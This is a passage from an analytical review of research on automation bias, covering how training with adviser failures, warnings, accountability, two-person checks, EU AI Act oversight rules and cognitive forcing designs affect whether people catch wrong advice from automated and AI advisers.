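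The adviser detected all ten faults for one group but missed two for the other. To make sure these students noticed the misses, the experimenters had them record every fault and told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done. The adviser's diagnoses were correct for both groups.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The adviser handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

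| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute shortly before a fault (faults 1–9) | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Relevant readings opened to verify a diagnosis (faults 1–9) | about 60% | about 60% |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

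Bahner and colleagues counted a student as failing to notice a fault if a reading went beyond the outer limit of its range before the student responded. The percentages for the first missed fault correspond to 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 19 to 81 percentage points.

It is also unclear how the practice worked. Trained students opened about a third more readings during quiet periods, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Yet students who caught the first fault the adviser missed had not monitored the system measurably more than those who overlooked it. Practice may have taught students what an unannounced fault looks like, which would help them recognise one without looking more often. The experiment also had so few students that it could have failed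 to detect a real link between monitoring and catching the fault.

### Protection against one kind of failure

Practice with missed faults did not measurably protect students against wrong diagnoses. About three quarters of them followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost equal numbers in each group.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because the wrong diagnosis came last. By then every student had seen the adviser miss two faults, so the groups no longer differed in whether they had met a failure. The checking scores for the first nine faults are a better test, because the adviser had not yet failed during the session, but they showed no difference between the groups either. The high error rate at the end still shows that most students trusted a diagnosis from an adviser that had just missed two of the last four faults.

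Bahner and colleagues conclude that people judge each function of an adviser separately, and consider this desirable. In training, the adviser had missed faults but had never given a wrong diagnosis, so it was reasonable to doubt its alarms more than its diagnoses. Earlier work by Muir and Moray, which they cite, found instead that distrust spread from one function of a system to another. Researchers who study simple warning systems also disagree about whether obeying an alarm and relaxing when there is none are independent habits.

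Another possible explanation is that students who practised with missed faults got used to looking at readings during quiet periods, a habit that does not help them verify a diagnosis. If beliefs about each function matter more than habits, one convincing demonstration of a wrong diagnosis might be enough to correct them, whereas changing habits would take repeated practice at each kind of check. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but under either one trainers have to include every kind of failure that matters, as Bahner and colleagues recommend.

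This is manageable for an adviser with two functions. A chatbot that answers legal questions might invent a court case, misread a real one, overlook a recent change in the law or apply the right rule to the wrong facts. Each error takes a different check to catch. If training protects people as narrowly as it did in Berlin, a lawyer who has practised spotting invented cases may still accept a misreading of a real one.

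The students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened 49% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, while those who caught it had opened 89%. This gap is much larger than any effect of the training, which suggests that students' checking habits mattered more for this error than practice with missed faults. About a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it, so feedback should cover both which readings trainees opened and whether they caught the failure.

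The adviser's wrong diagnosis misled 74% of the students in this experiment, compared with 21% in the earlier one. In the group's later experiment, with 88 students, it misled 20% of those who had not seen an early failure. All three experiments used versions of the same simulation, so which fault the adviser gets wrong may affect the error rate as much as training does. This is a reason not to compare training methods across experiments.

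### What one live failure taught

Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% failed to notice the first fault the adviser missed, but only 22% failed to notice the second. They seem to have learned about as much from a single failure during the test as the others had from the training, presumably because they realised what had happened when the readings went out of range. The trained group's error rate stayed the same, which suggests that the second fault was not simply easier to spot.

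The similar results at the second fault, 2 of 9 students against 2 of 11, are weak evidence that the groups had become equally good. The data are compatible with the trained group being better by roughly 40 percentage points or the other group being better by roughly 30.

If we take the figures at face value, training prevented about 0.6 missed faults per person, nearly all of them at the first failure. Whether this justifies the effort depends on how much harm a missed fault does. If each one costs $500, the benefit is about $300 per trainee, which might not cover the cost of running the course. If the first missed fault could kill the crew, it is better for them to learn from that failure in training than on the job.

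Training is also more valuable when failures at work stay hidden. Failures in AutoCAMS are visible to the operator, because an overlooked fault soon drives the readings out of range and the alarm stays on after a wrong repair. A clerk who pays an invoice twice may never find out, but a trainer can show her each error the same day.

### How long the effect lasts

The experiment with 88 students gives some evidence on how long the effect lasts, although the early failure came at the start of the working session, not in a separate training course. Of the 44 students who saw that failure, 2 made commission errors, compared with 9 of the 44 who did not see it. This supports the idea that encountering a wrong diagnosis helps people resist a later one, which the first training experiment left open. The result is fragile, because an exact test gives a p-value of 0.049, and one more error in the group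 that saw the failure would have raised it above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Both errors came from students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses since the early failure. None of the 22 students who had seen only five followed the wrong diagnosis. The protection may have started to wear off, but a difference of two people could easily be due to chance. There was no sign that students checked less after seeing more correct diagnoses.

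A later experiment left a longer gap between training and test. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a process-control simulation. Depending on the group, the automated system worked perfectly, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. A week later, all three groups spent three hours with a system that both missed and misdiagnosed faults. People who had trained with missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, which fits the narrow protection found in Berlin. Wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did.

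The three kinds of training had produced different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test. People may still have retained the lesson, since ratings of trust are a poor guide to how much they check the adviser's output. A week is also short compared with the years someone may spend with the same adviser, most of them without a noticeable failure.

### The risk of too much distrust

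Trainees have to encounter failures far more often than they will at work. With an adviser that is 99% reliable, they would need about 200 cases on average to encounter two failures, which would take 20 hours at the Berlin pace of ten faults an hour. Bahner and colleagues fitted two failures into one hour by having the adviser miss 20% of faults.

A trainee who takes such a rate literally will check too much. A check of the 99% reliable invoice adviser cost the clerk's firm $4 and was worth $4. If the clerk left training believing that the adviser was wrong in 20% of cases, she would value the same check at $80. She would then keep checking small invoices for which a check costs more than it saves. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that aids can do more harm than good once their reliability falls below about 70–75%. A course in which the adviser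 failed in three cases out of ten would therefore give trainees an adviser they might do better without.

Trainers could reduce this risk by telling trainees the true failure rate, or by following the failures with a long run of correct advice. The 88-student experiment offers some support for the second option, because a run of correct diagnoses restored students' trust without reducing their checking. Reichenbach and colleagues also found that, in this task, students who had seen the early failure checked more than the others but did not take measurably longer to accept or reject a diagnosis.

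Neither experiment reports how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so the rate of under-reliance is unknown. It was probably low, because the readings in AutoCAMS show clearly whether most diagnoses are right, and a suspicious operator who checks a correct one will usually accept it. A radiologist who doubts a correct alert, by contrast, may be looking at a faint shadow that could be a tumour or nothing. A second look may not settle the question, and where it doesn't, more suspicion could easily lead to more rejections of correct advice.

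In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, failures had a small effect on bids for the AI drawing tool, which suggests that a few visible failures need not put people off a current AI system altogether. Participants did not have to check the tool's work, so the experiment does not show whether visible failures make people better at catching its errors.

### Whether training can prevent automation bias

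Parasuraman and Manzey are much more pessimistic in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They write that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. But Manzey also co-authored the Berlin experiments, and two years after the review he and his colleagues wrote that direct experience of failures might effectively counter automation bias. They suggested considering it in operator training.

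These positions are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since 2 of the 11 students who had practised with missed faults still overlooked the next one, and most of the group followed a wrong diagnosis. But the review's statement is too strong if readers take it to mean that no training makes a difference. The effect at the first missed fault would matter in any control room, even if its true size is nearer the bottom of the interval.

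The Berlin results support the review's conclusion about instructions. The experimenters warned every student that the adviser could fail, but 80% of those who had only the warning still overlooked the first fault it missed. The same group shows why simple practice may not help. These students spent an hour with an adviser that made no mistakes, which builds complacency. Practice with failures gives trainees the opposite experience, so evidence that ordinary practice does not work is little reason to doubt it.

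The two bodies of evidence also cover different people and time spans. The review draws on studies of experts and novices, and of individuals and teams. It gives good reason to expect that bias will persist despite the training professionals normally receive. The Berlin experiments tested engineering students on a new task within hours of their first using the adviser. They show that one kind of practice can reduce one kind of error in the short term.

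Bias among trained professionals does not show that practice with failures is useless. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message had trained for a long time, but their error is evidence against this method only if they had practised with false messages of that kind.

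## Warnings, accountability and teaching about the adviser's limits

A one-sentence warning on a screen is easier to provide than practice with failures, which takes a simulator, a trainer and a few hours. The warning might state that AI systems in general make mistakes, or give this adviser's error rate. It might also remind users that they will be accountable for the decision, or describe the kinds of case the adviser tends to get wrong.

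### General warnings and stated error rates

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) report three experiments from Matute's laboratory at the University of Deusto. Participants played clinicians who decided whether images of tissue showed a fictitious disease, based on whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of the first 60 images. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other ten, all of which had the same 60/40 mix of cells. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

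In the first experiment, which had 175 students, some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments recruited 198 and 243 people online, some of whom read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment also had a group who worked without the AI. The last column averages the error rates for the five kinds of image on which the AI was right.

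| | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 1.6% |
| Experiment 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 1.2% |
| Experiment 1: told nothing | 29% | 1.0% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 1.5% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 1.2% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 1.2% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 0.8% |
| Experiment 3: no AI (errors on the same images) | 4% | 3.0% |

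Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. On average it did, but the difference between the two groups was not significant. A rough 95% interval for that difference runs from 19 percentage points in favour of the "20% wrong" message to 5 points against it. The only significant difference was in the second half of the AI-assisted images, between the "20% wrong" group and the group told nothing. Earlier experiments by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute cite, found that people accepted less advice when they knew the AI's accuracy, however it was phrased.

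The messages do not seem to have worked by teaching people how often the AI was wrong. Students who had read nothing about its accuracy estimated its error rate at 22% on average, closer to the real 17% than any other group, yet they followed wrong advice most often. Those who had read "80% correct" guessed 35%. Perhaps the messages mainly reminded people to look at the cells.

The general warning cut acceptance of wrong advice by about 13 points in the second experiment and 3 in the third, where the effect was not significant. Chance could easily produce a gap that size. Pooling the two experiments gives a reduction of about 9 points, with a rough interval of 1 to 16.

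The third experiment also tested whether people kept making the AI's error after the AI was switched off. On the relevant images, the error rate was 24% for people who had used the AI without a warning, 15% for those who had used it with a warning, and 6% for those who had never used it. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected people, because only the unwarned group differed significantly from the group without AI. But testing whether the warning helped requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups directly, and they did not differ significantly from each other.

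People working alone got about 97% of the first 60 images right, while the AI got 83%. People who had the AI's help got about 94%, whether or not they had read the warning, so they would have done better without it. In the flight and spacecraft experiments, by contrast, the adviser improved overall performance. Because the image task was easy, anyone who looked carefully could usually see the answer, which explains why the warnings led people to reject so little correct advice. A warning could do more harm where the evidence is ambiguous.

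Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of people using AI systems that sometimes give plausible but false answers. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods they covered. In one randomized trial, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as often as those who did not.

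### More checking without better decisions

A warning can also change how people check without changing what they decide. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, mostly psychology students, played recruiters. An AI dashboard rated ten applicants for each of two jobs, and participants chose the best five. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated a third because it didn't recognise an academic title. One group read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. A control group read only about how the dashboard worked.

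For the first job, the warned group opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information about applicants, against 8.3 for the control group. For the second job, the groups differed most clearly in how many transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot they opened (2.3 against 1.2). But they did not differ significantly in how many of the five best applicants they chose for either job. The warned group chose 4.39 for each job, while the control group chose 4.10 for the first and 4.46 for the second.

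One reason may be that the control group already chose well, which left little room for improvement. Another is that the dashboard's errors were visible only in the applicants' profiles, so people could not find them by reading more chatbot transcripts. The warning told people to check everything, which is hard to do for ten applicants in ten minutes.

The warned group nevertheless rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.26 on a five-point scale against 3.72. This score partly reflects how much they had checked, because two of its four questions asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the ratings unchecked. Even so, a manager who asked these recruiters how well they had done would have got the wrong impression of the warning's effect.

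### Personal responsibility

A third group in the recruitment experiment read that they were obliged to verify the dashboard's ratings, were responsible for the decision, and would have to answer questions about their reasoning. The instructions cited the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. This group reported feeling more responsible than the control group (3.50 against 2.64 out of five), but they did not check measurably more or choose better applicants.

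Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability in simulated flights in 2000. According to Kupfer and colleagues, people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that accountability helps when people must justify how they decided, but not when they answer only for the result. Other research supports this distinction, but these two experiments don't fit it well. The recruiters expected to explain their reasoning and did not improve, while accountability for overall performance, which sounds more like a result, helped in the flight simulator. Kupfer and colleagues also suggest, more convincingly, that people in experiments already expect someone to evaluate them, so a control group may feel nearly as accountable as the group that receives the instruction.

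Who delivers the message may matter too. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, notes that in earlier studies the researcher was present and acted as an authority figure. The recruiters learned of their responsibility from a printed sheet. Half of Wilkins's 40 participants were told, with no authority figure in the room, that they would be interviewed after a computer game. This changed how many resources they shared with an automated partner, but the game did not test whether they would catch bad advice.

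The effect of accountability may also depend on how reliable the adviser is. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but not if they were accountable. Accountability might help less when an adviser rarely fails, because careful users would have fewer mistakes to catch.

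Accountability may also do less for professionals, who already answer for their decisions. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern after the fact, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

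Lawyers are a harsher test of accountability, since judges can punish them for what they file. Courts in several countries have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that an AI system invented, yet a public database that Blanchard and colleagues cite listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI fabrications by May 2026. The threat of punishment has not stopped the problem, but the rate of fabrication can't be calculated from this count because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI in that time.

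### Two-person crews and lessons about automation bias

Organisations often add a second person to catch the first one's mistakes. In another experiment for NASA, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on simulated flights. As in the founding experiment, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped monitor the instruments and did multiplication problems.

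Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (54%). Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The pairs' miss rate was nowhere near that low, probably because both members relied on the same aid and each could assume that the other was watching. The arithmetic problems will also have distracted the co-pilots, although real co-pilots have other work to do too.

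The same experiment compared three kinds of instruction. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

| Instruction | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 (64%) |
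| You must check | 3.31 (55%) |
| You must check, plus a lesson on automation bias | 2.59 (43%) |

Only the lesson made a significant difference. Adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen instruction had no effect, perhaps because people soon stop noticing a word that always appears.

The lesson did not reduce omission errors, though it explained how to prevent them. A wrong instruction can prompt people to remember the lesson, but nothing prompts them when the aid misses an event. In the Berlin experiment, by contrast, practice with missed faults helped people notice unannounced faults but not wrong diagnoses. A course could combine the two methods, but neither experiment tested this. Skitka gives no figures for how often students rejected correct instructions, so it is unclear whether the lesson made them more discerning or only more sceptical.

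### Teaching where the adviser goes wrong

People can't learn from any of these messages which advice to doubt. Suppose the invoice clerk's adviser is 99% reliable and makes 100 errors in 10,000 invoices, 60 of them among the 500 invoices in foreign currencies. As before, a check costs $4 and catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error costs $500, so checking every invoice only breaks even. Checking only the foreign ones would cost $2,000 and prevent $24,000 in losses. The other invoices have an error rate of about 0.4%, so checking one would save only $1.68 on average, and she is right not to check them.

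In 2023, Cabrera, Perer and Hong studied 225 people who had to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds with an AI's help. Some participants saw short descriptions of how the AI performed on particular kinds of case. The descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people spot the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was accurate, whereas a general warning can at best help them spot failures.

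Teaching users where an adviser fails requires first finding its failure patterns. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated this step in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their algorithm looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little, and a language model then describes each group in words. Users learn these patterns by working through examples with feedback, so the method combines instruction with practice. It raised accuracy by about 5% when people looked for traffic lights in blurry photographs, but did not help them answer written questions. People who received advice on when to rely on the AI, without the lessons, did worse.

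Blanchard and colleagues consider this kind of targeted information promising but say the evidence is still limited. No study in their review compared users' scrutiny of riskier and safer subject matter within the same experiment. The method also works only if the failures follow a pattern users can recognise. Vicente and Matute's AI would have been ideal for this method, because it failed on one visible mix of cells, but the warnings did not mention that pattern. A language model's errors are harder to describe, and a new version may make different ones.

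Teaching people how to use an AI system is no substitute for teaching them its limits. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem on which GPT-4 tended to mislead them. About 84% of those without AI solved it, compared with about 70% of those with AI alone and 60% of those who also had a short training in prompting. The training may have made them more confident in the tool without showing them where it would fail.

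### Physicians with AI training

Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

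Physicians given the flawed recommendations averaged 73%, compared with 85% for those given the unaltered ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 21). If the errors did not lower scores on the three cases without them, the loss on the three cases that contained errors was about twice the overall difference.

The trial shows that this training did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better without it.

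### What European law asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as software for selecting job applicants, to limit harm. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, disregard or override its output, and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias.

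These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, has postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

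There is little evidence that awareness alone helps much. In the third Deusto experiment, 85% of warned participants and 81% of unwarned ones said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, yet both groups followed about a third of the wrong recommendations. Skitka's lesson on automation bias, the closest match to the Act's wording, reduced one kind of error by about a third compared with the usual instructions, but had no measurable effect on the other. A provider who met this part of Article 14 with a paragraph in the user manual could expect a smaller effect than the lesson had.

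The requirement that overseers understand the system's limitations is more promising, if the information they receive is as specific as the descriptions Cabrera and colleagues used. A recruiter told only that the system is 95% accurate would not know that it fails to recognise certain foreign degrees.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks are probably more independent than those of Skitka's crews, who shared one display and one set of buttons. But if both people see the system's match before they compare the faces, it may mislead them in the same way.

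## Making users think before they accept advice

Warnings and lessons come before the work starts, so users have to remember them when they get bad advice. A designer can instead add a step that users must complete before accepting a recommendation. For example, the invoice clerk's screen might hide the recommendation until she has entered her own decision. This method is called cognitive forcing. It comes largely from medicine, where doctors use checklists, take a "diagnostic time-out" or rule out an alternative before they settle on a diagnosis.

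### Why people accept advice without judging it

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, base their case for cognitive forcing on dual-process theory. This theory holds that people make most decisions with fast, automatic shortcuts and seldom use slow, deliberate analysis, because it takes effort. Judging every recommendation on its merits would take a lot of analysis, so Buçinca and colleagues hypothesize that people instead form a general rule about the adviser, such as "it's usually right", and apply it to every case. An explanation may not help, because people can treat it as a further sign that the adviser is competent without checking its content. Cognitive forcing adds a step that should interrupt the shortcut and get people to look at the case itself.

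Someone whose adviser is right more often than she is may do well to follow a general rule of trusting it. In a 2022 blog post, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman also suggested that the harder problems arise when people think deliberately but are guided by mistaken beliefs or intuitions. Making these people pause doesn't give them any new information.

### What the user sees

Researchers have tested several kinds of forcing step, and each leaves the user an easy way round it.

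| Design | What the user sees | Easiest way through |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first | The case alone, then the advice once the user has entered an answer, which they can change | Enter any answer |
| Wait | A message that the AI is processing the case, then the advice | Do something else meanwhile |
| Ask | The case, with a button that reveals the advice | Click every time, or never |
| Partial explanation | Advice with some of the reasoning left out, for the user to work out | Ignore the reasoning |
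| Implied answer | An argument or calculation that leads to the answer without stating it | Keep one's own answer |

### Choosing a healthier meal

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three designs on 199 online workers. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how much each would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and recommended replacing a different one.

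Each participant answered two blocks of questions, with a different design in each. One design had no AI. Two ordinary designs showed the advice and explanation immediately, and one of these added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs made people decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to see it. Results for these three did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

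| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed its choice of what to remove | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: followed its whole recommendation | – | 30% | 26% |
| AI wrong: whole answer right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All questions: removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: whole answer right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

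Forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance in the choice of which ingredient to remove, but not in the decision as a whole. They also undid less than half of the harm from wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design removed the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people without any AI.

Total scores did not improve, which suggests that forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that people removed the right ingredient on about 72% of these questions with the ordinary designs and about 67% with the forcing designs. Each block had nine questions where the AI was right and three where it was wrong, so a loss of 5 points on the nine nearly cancelled a gain of 19 points on the three. With an adviser that was right 95% of the time, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by about 4 points. The 5-point loss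 is a rough estimate and could be due to chance.

A participant who copied the AI every time would have got 75% of the answers entirely right, more than twice the average in any group. Participants lost more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice, and forcing them to think did not fix that.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but these differences were not significant. Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it, because participants who gave lower ratings for trust and preference did better when the AI was wrong. But the correlation could also arise because participants who noticed the AI's mistakes trusted it less as a result.

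The researchers also measured *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants at the median. In the higher group, forcing reduced the share who followed the AI's wrong choice of what to remove, from 77% to 57%. In the lower group, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant. When the AI was wrong, forcing also significantly raised the share of fully correct answers in the higher group, from 2% to 11%, but the rise from 3% to 6% in the lower group was not significant.

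Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing users to think before they accept advice could widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't. The evidence for this is mixed. When participants chose what to remove, the share of right answers rose by 21 points in one group and 17 in the other, and both gains were significant. The people who enjoyed thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while the others rated both about the same. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter steps might suit people who are less inclined to think hard, because these people may benefit more and still accept the steps.

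### Reminders, highlighting and implied answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. Because this included the comparison group, the experiment measured the effect of adding further steps beyond answering first.

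One group received advice that ended with a reminder to verify it because the AI might not have their full context. A second group saw red or pink highlighting on words the model had generated with low confidence. A third group received advice that only implied the answer. On the logic questions, the advice was right about half the time. The table covers the cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

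| Logic questions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Highlighting and implied answers both significantly reduced over-reliance. Bo and colleagues measured how well people told right advice from wrong by dividing the share of right advice they followed by the share of wrong advice they followed. Only the disclaimer significantly improved this ratio (p = 0.04).

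A one-sentence disclaimer did best, which is surprising because general warnings achieved little in other experiments. The result may be due to chance, because Bo and colleagues tested this ratio twelve times across the two tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. Each participant also saw the disclaimer only four times, and they acknowledge that regular users might learn to ignore it.

On the bean task, none of the designs made people better at telling helpful advice from harmful advice. The implied-answer version gave every step of a calculation except the last. With it, the share of people who moved their estimate towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards harmful advice fell from 85% to 57%. Many people may have decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the trouble, and so used less advice of both kinds.

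No design significantly improved final accuracy on either task. On the logic questions, people's confidence also rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the AI's advice than when they made the right choice. Users' own reports would therefore be a poor measure of whether a forcing step helped them.

### Partial explanations

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested explanations that leave some reasoning for the user to complete. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, lists this among several studies showing that methods like this can reduce over-reliance and improve decisions. As in the meal experiment, people who enjoyed effortful thinking benefited more.

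People in the experiment engaged with the forcing step when they felt able to work out the answer themselves and otherwise relied on the AI, which helps explain when forcing works. Relying on the AI for a hard question could be sensible if it is more likely to be right than they are. But it also means that people may think least about the cases where a mistake is hardest to spot.

### Advice on request or after a disagreement

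Making users think before they accept advice is harder to justify when the adviser is more reliable, because users have more correct advice to wrongly reject. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) used an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Participants looked at pairs of photographs and decided whether both showed the same person, as a passport officer does.

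In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict immediately for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest, which they did only 27% of the time. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. When people had to request the advice, they did slightly worse on pairs the AI got right and somewhat better on pairs it got wrong, though the improvement was not significant. They tended to follow the advice they requested, presumably because they had asked when they were unsure.

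In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict but sometimes had to press a key to see its rating of how similar the two faces were. People followed the verdict less often when they asked for the rating than when they saw it by default. They may have asked because they already doubted the verdict. So a request for more information can mean that a user wants guidance or is looking for a reason to reject the AI's verdict.

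In the last experiment, 86 people decided first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted their answer. They could then change their answer.

| | Verdict shown immediately | Verdict shown after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer differed from its verdict | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| AI wrong: final answer matched its verdict | 28% | 38% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying or withholding advice can reduce over-reliance but also makes people use correct advice less often. The experiment with advice on request is consistent with this, because people were less accurate on pairs where they never saw the AI's correct verdict. But in the last experiment, the results across all decisions were the opposite. People who decided before seeing the advice disagreed with the AI less often when it was right and agreed with it more often when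 it was wrong.

Kokje and colleagues based their conclusion only on pairs where the verdict appeared. In the new design, it appeared only when the participant had already disagreed with the AI, so it is no surprise that people accepted it less often.

On face pairs that the AI got wrong, participants made the same mistake on their own 26% of the time, so they were not shown its verdict. Another 12% of the time, they started with the right answer but the AI's verdict changed their minds. The experiment included only nine pairs that the AI got wrong, so the result may depend on those particular faces.

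When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its verdict 59% of the time if it was right and 16% if it was wrong. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished right advice from wrong, was about 1.2. That is well above any value in Bo and colleagues' logic task, perhaps because a second look helps more with two faces than with a difficult argument.

### Questioning an AI's plan

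Many AI systems write a plan and then carry it out, so the user has to judge several steps and a long document. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review five plans by GPT-4o and the resulting drafts. The tasks included analysing product reviews and summarising a news article. Three plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step.

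Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then had to pick a step and identify what the AI had assumed. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the errors planted in the work.

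People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who answered the what-if question missed the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group without a prompt. The experiment is therefore better evidence for choosing one prompt over the other than for using a prompt at all. Users found the what-if question more helpful, although they missed more errors with it. Combining the prompts had no clear benefit, and none of the groups reported a significantly higher workload.

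Ghosh and colleagues also report a statistical model that contradicts these results. In the model, people prompted to look for assumptions were less likely to give accurate feedback than people without a prompt, and people judged flawed plans more accurately than sound ones. Both patterns are the opposite of those in the raw results. The researchers may have reversed the codes for right and wrong answers. If they did, the model would be evidence that the assumptions prompt works better than no prompt, which the simpler comparison could not establish.

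### Time, annoyance and habit

A forcing step takes time on every case, including the many where the advice is right. A radiologist who reads 100 images a day would spend 50 minutes waiting if each recommendation took 30 seconds to appear, and in an emergency even one delay could be too long. In Bo and colleagues' bean task, people given an implied answer spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the comparison group, relative to the time they had taken to answer alone. The disclaimer added little time, yet it was the only design that helped people tell good advice from bad, so slowing people down isn't enough.

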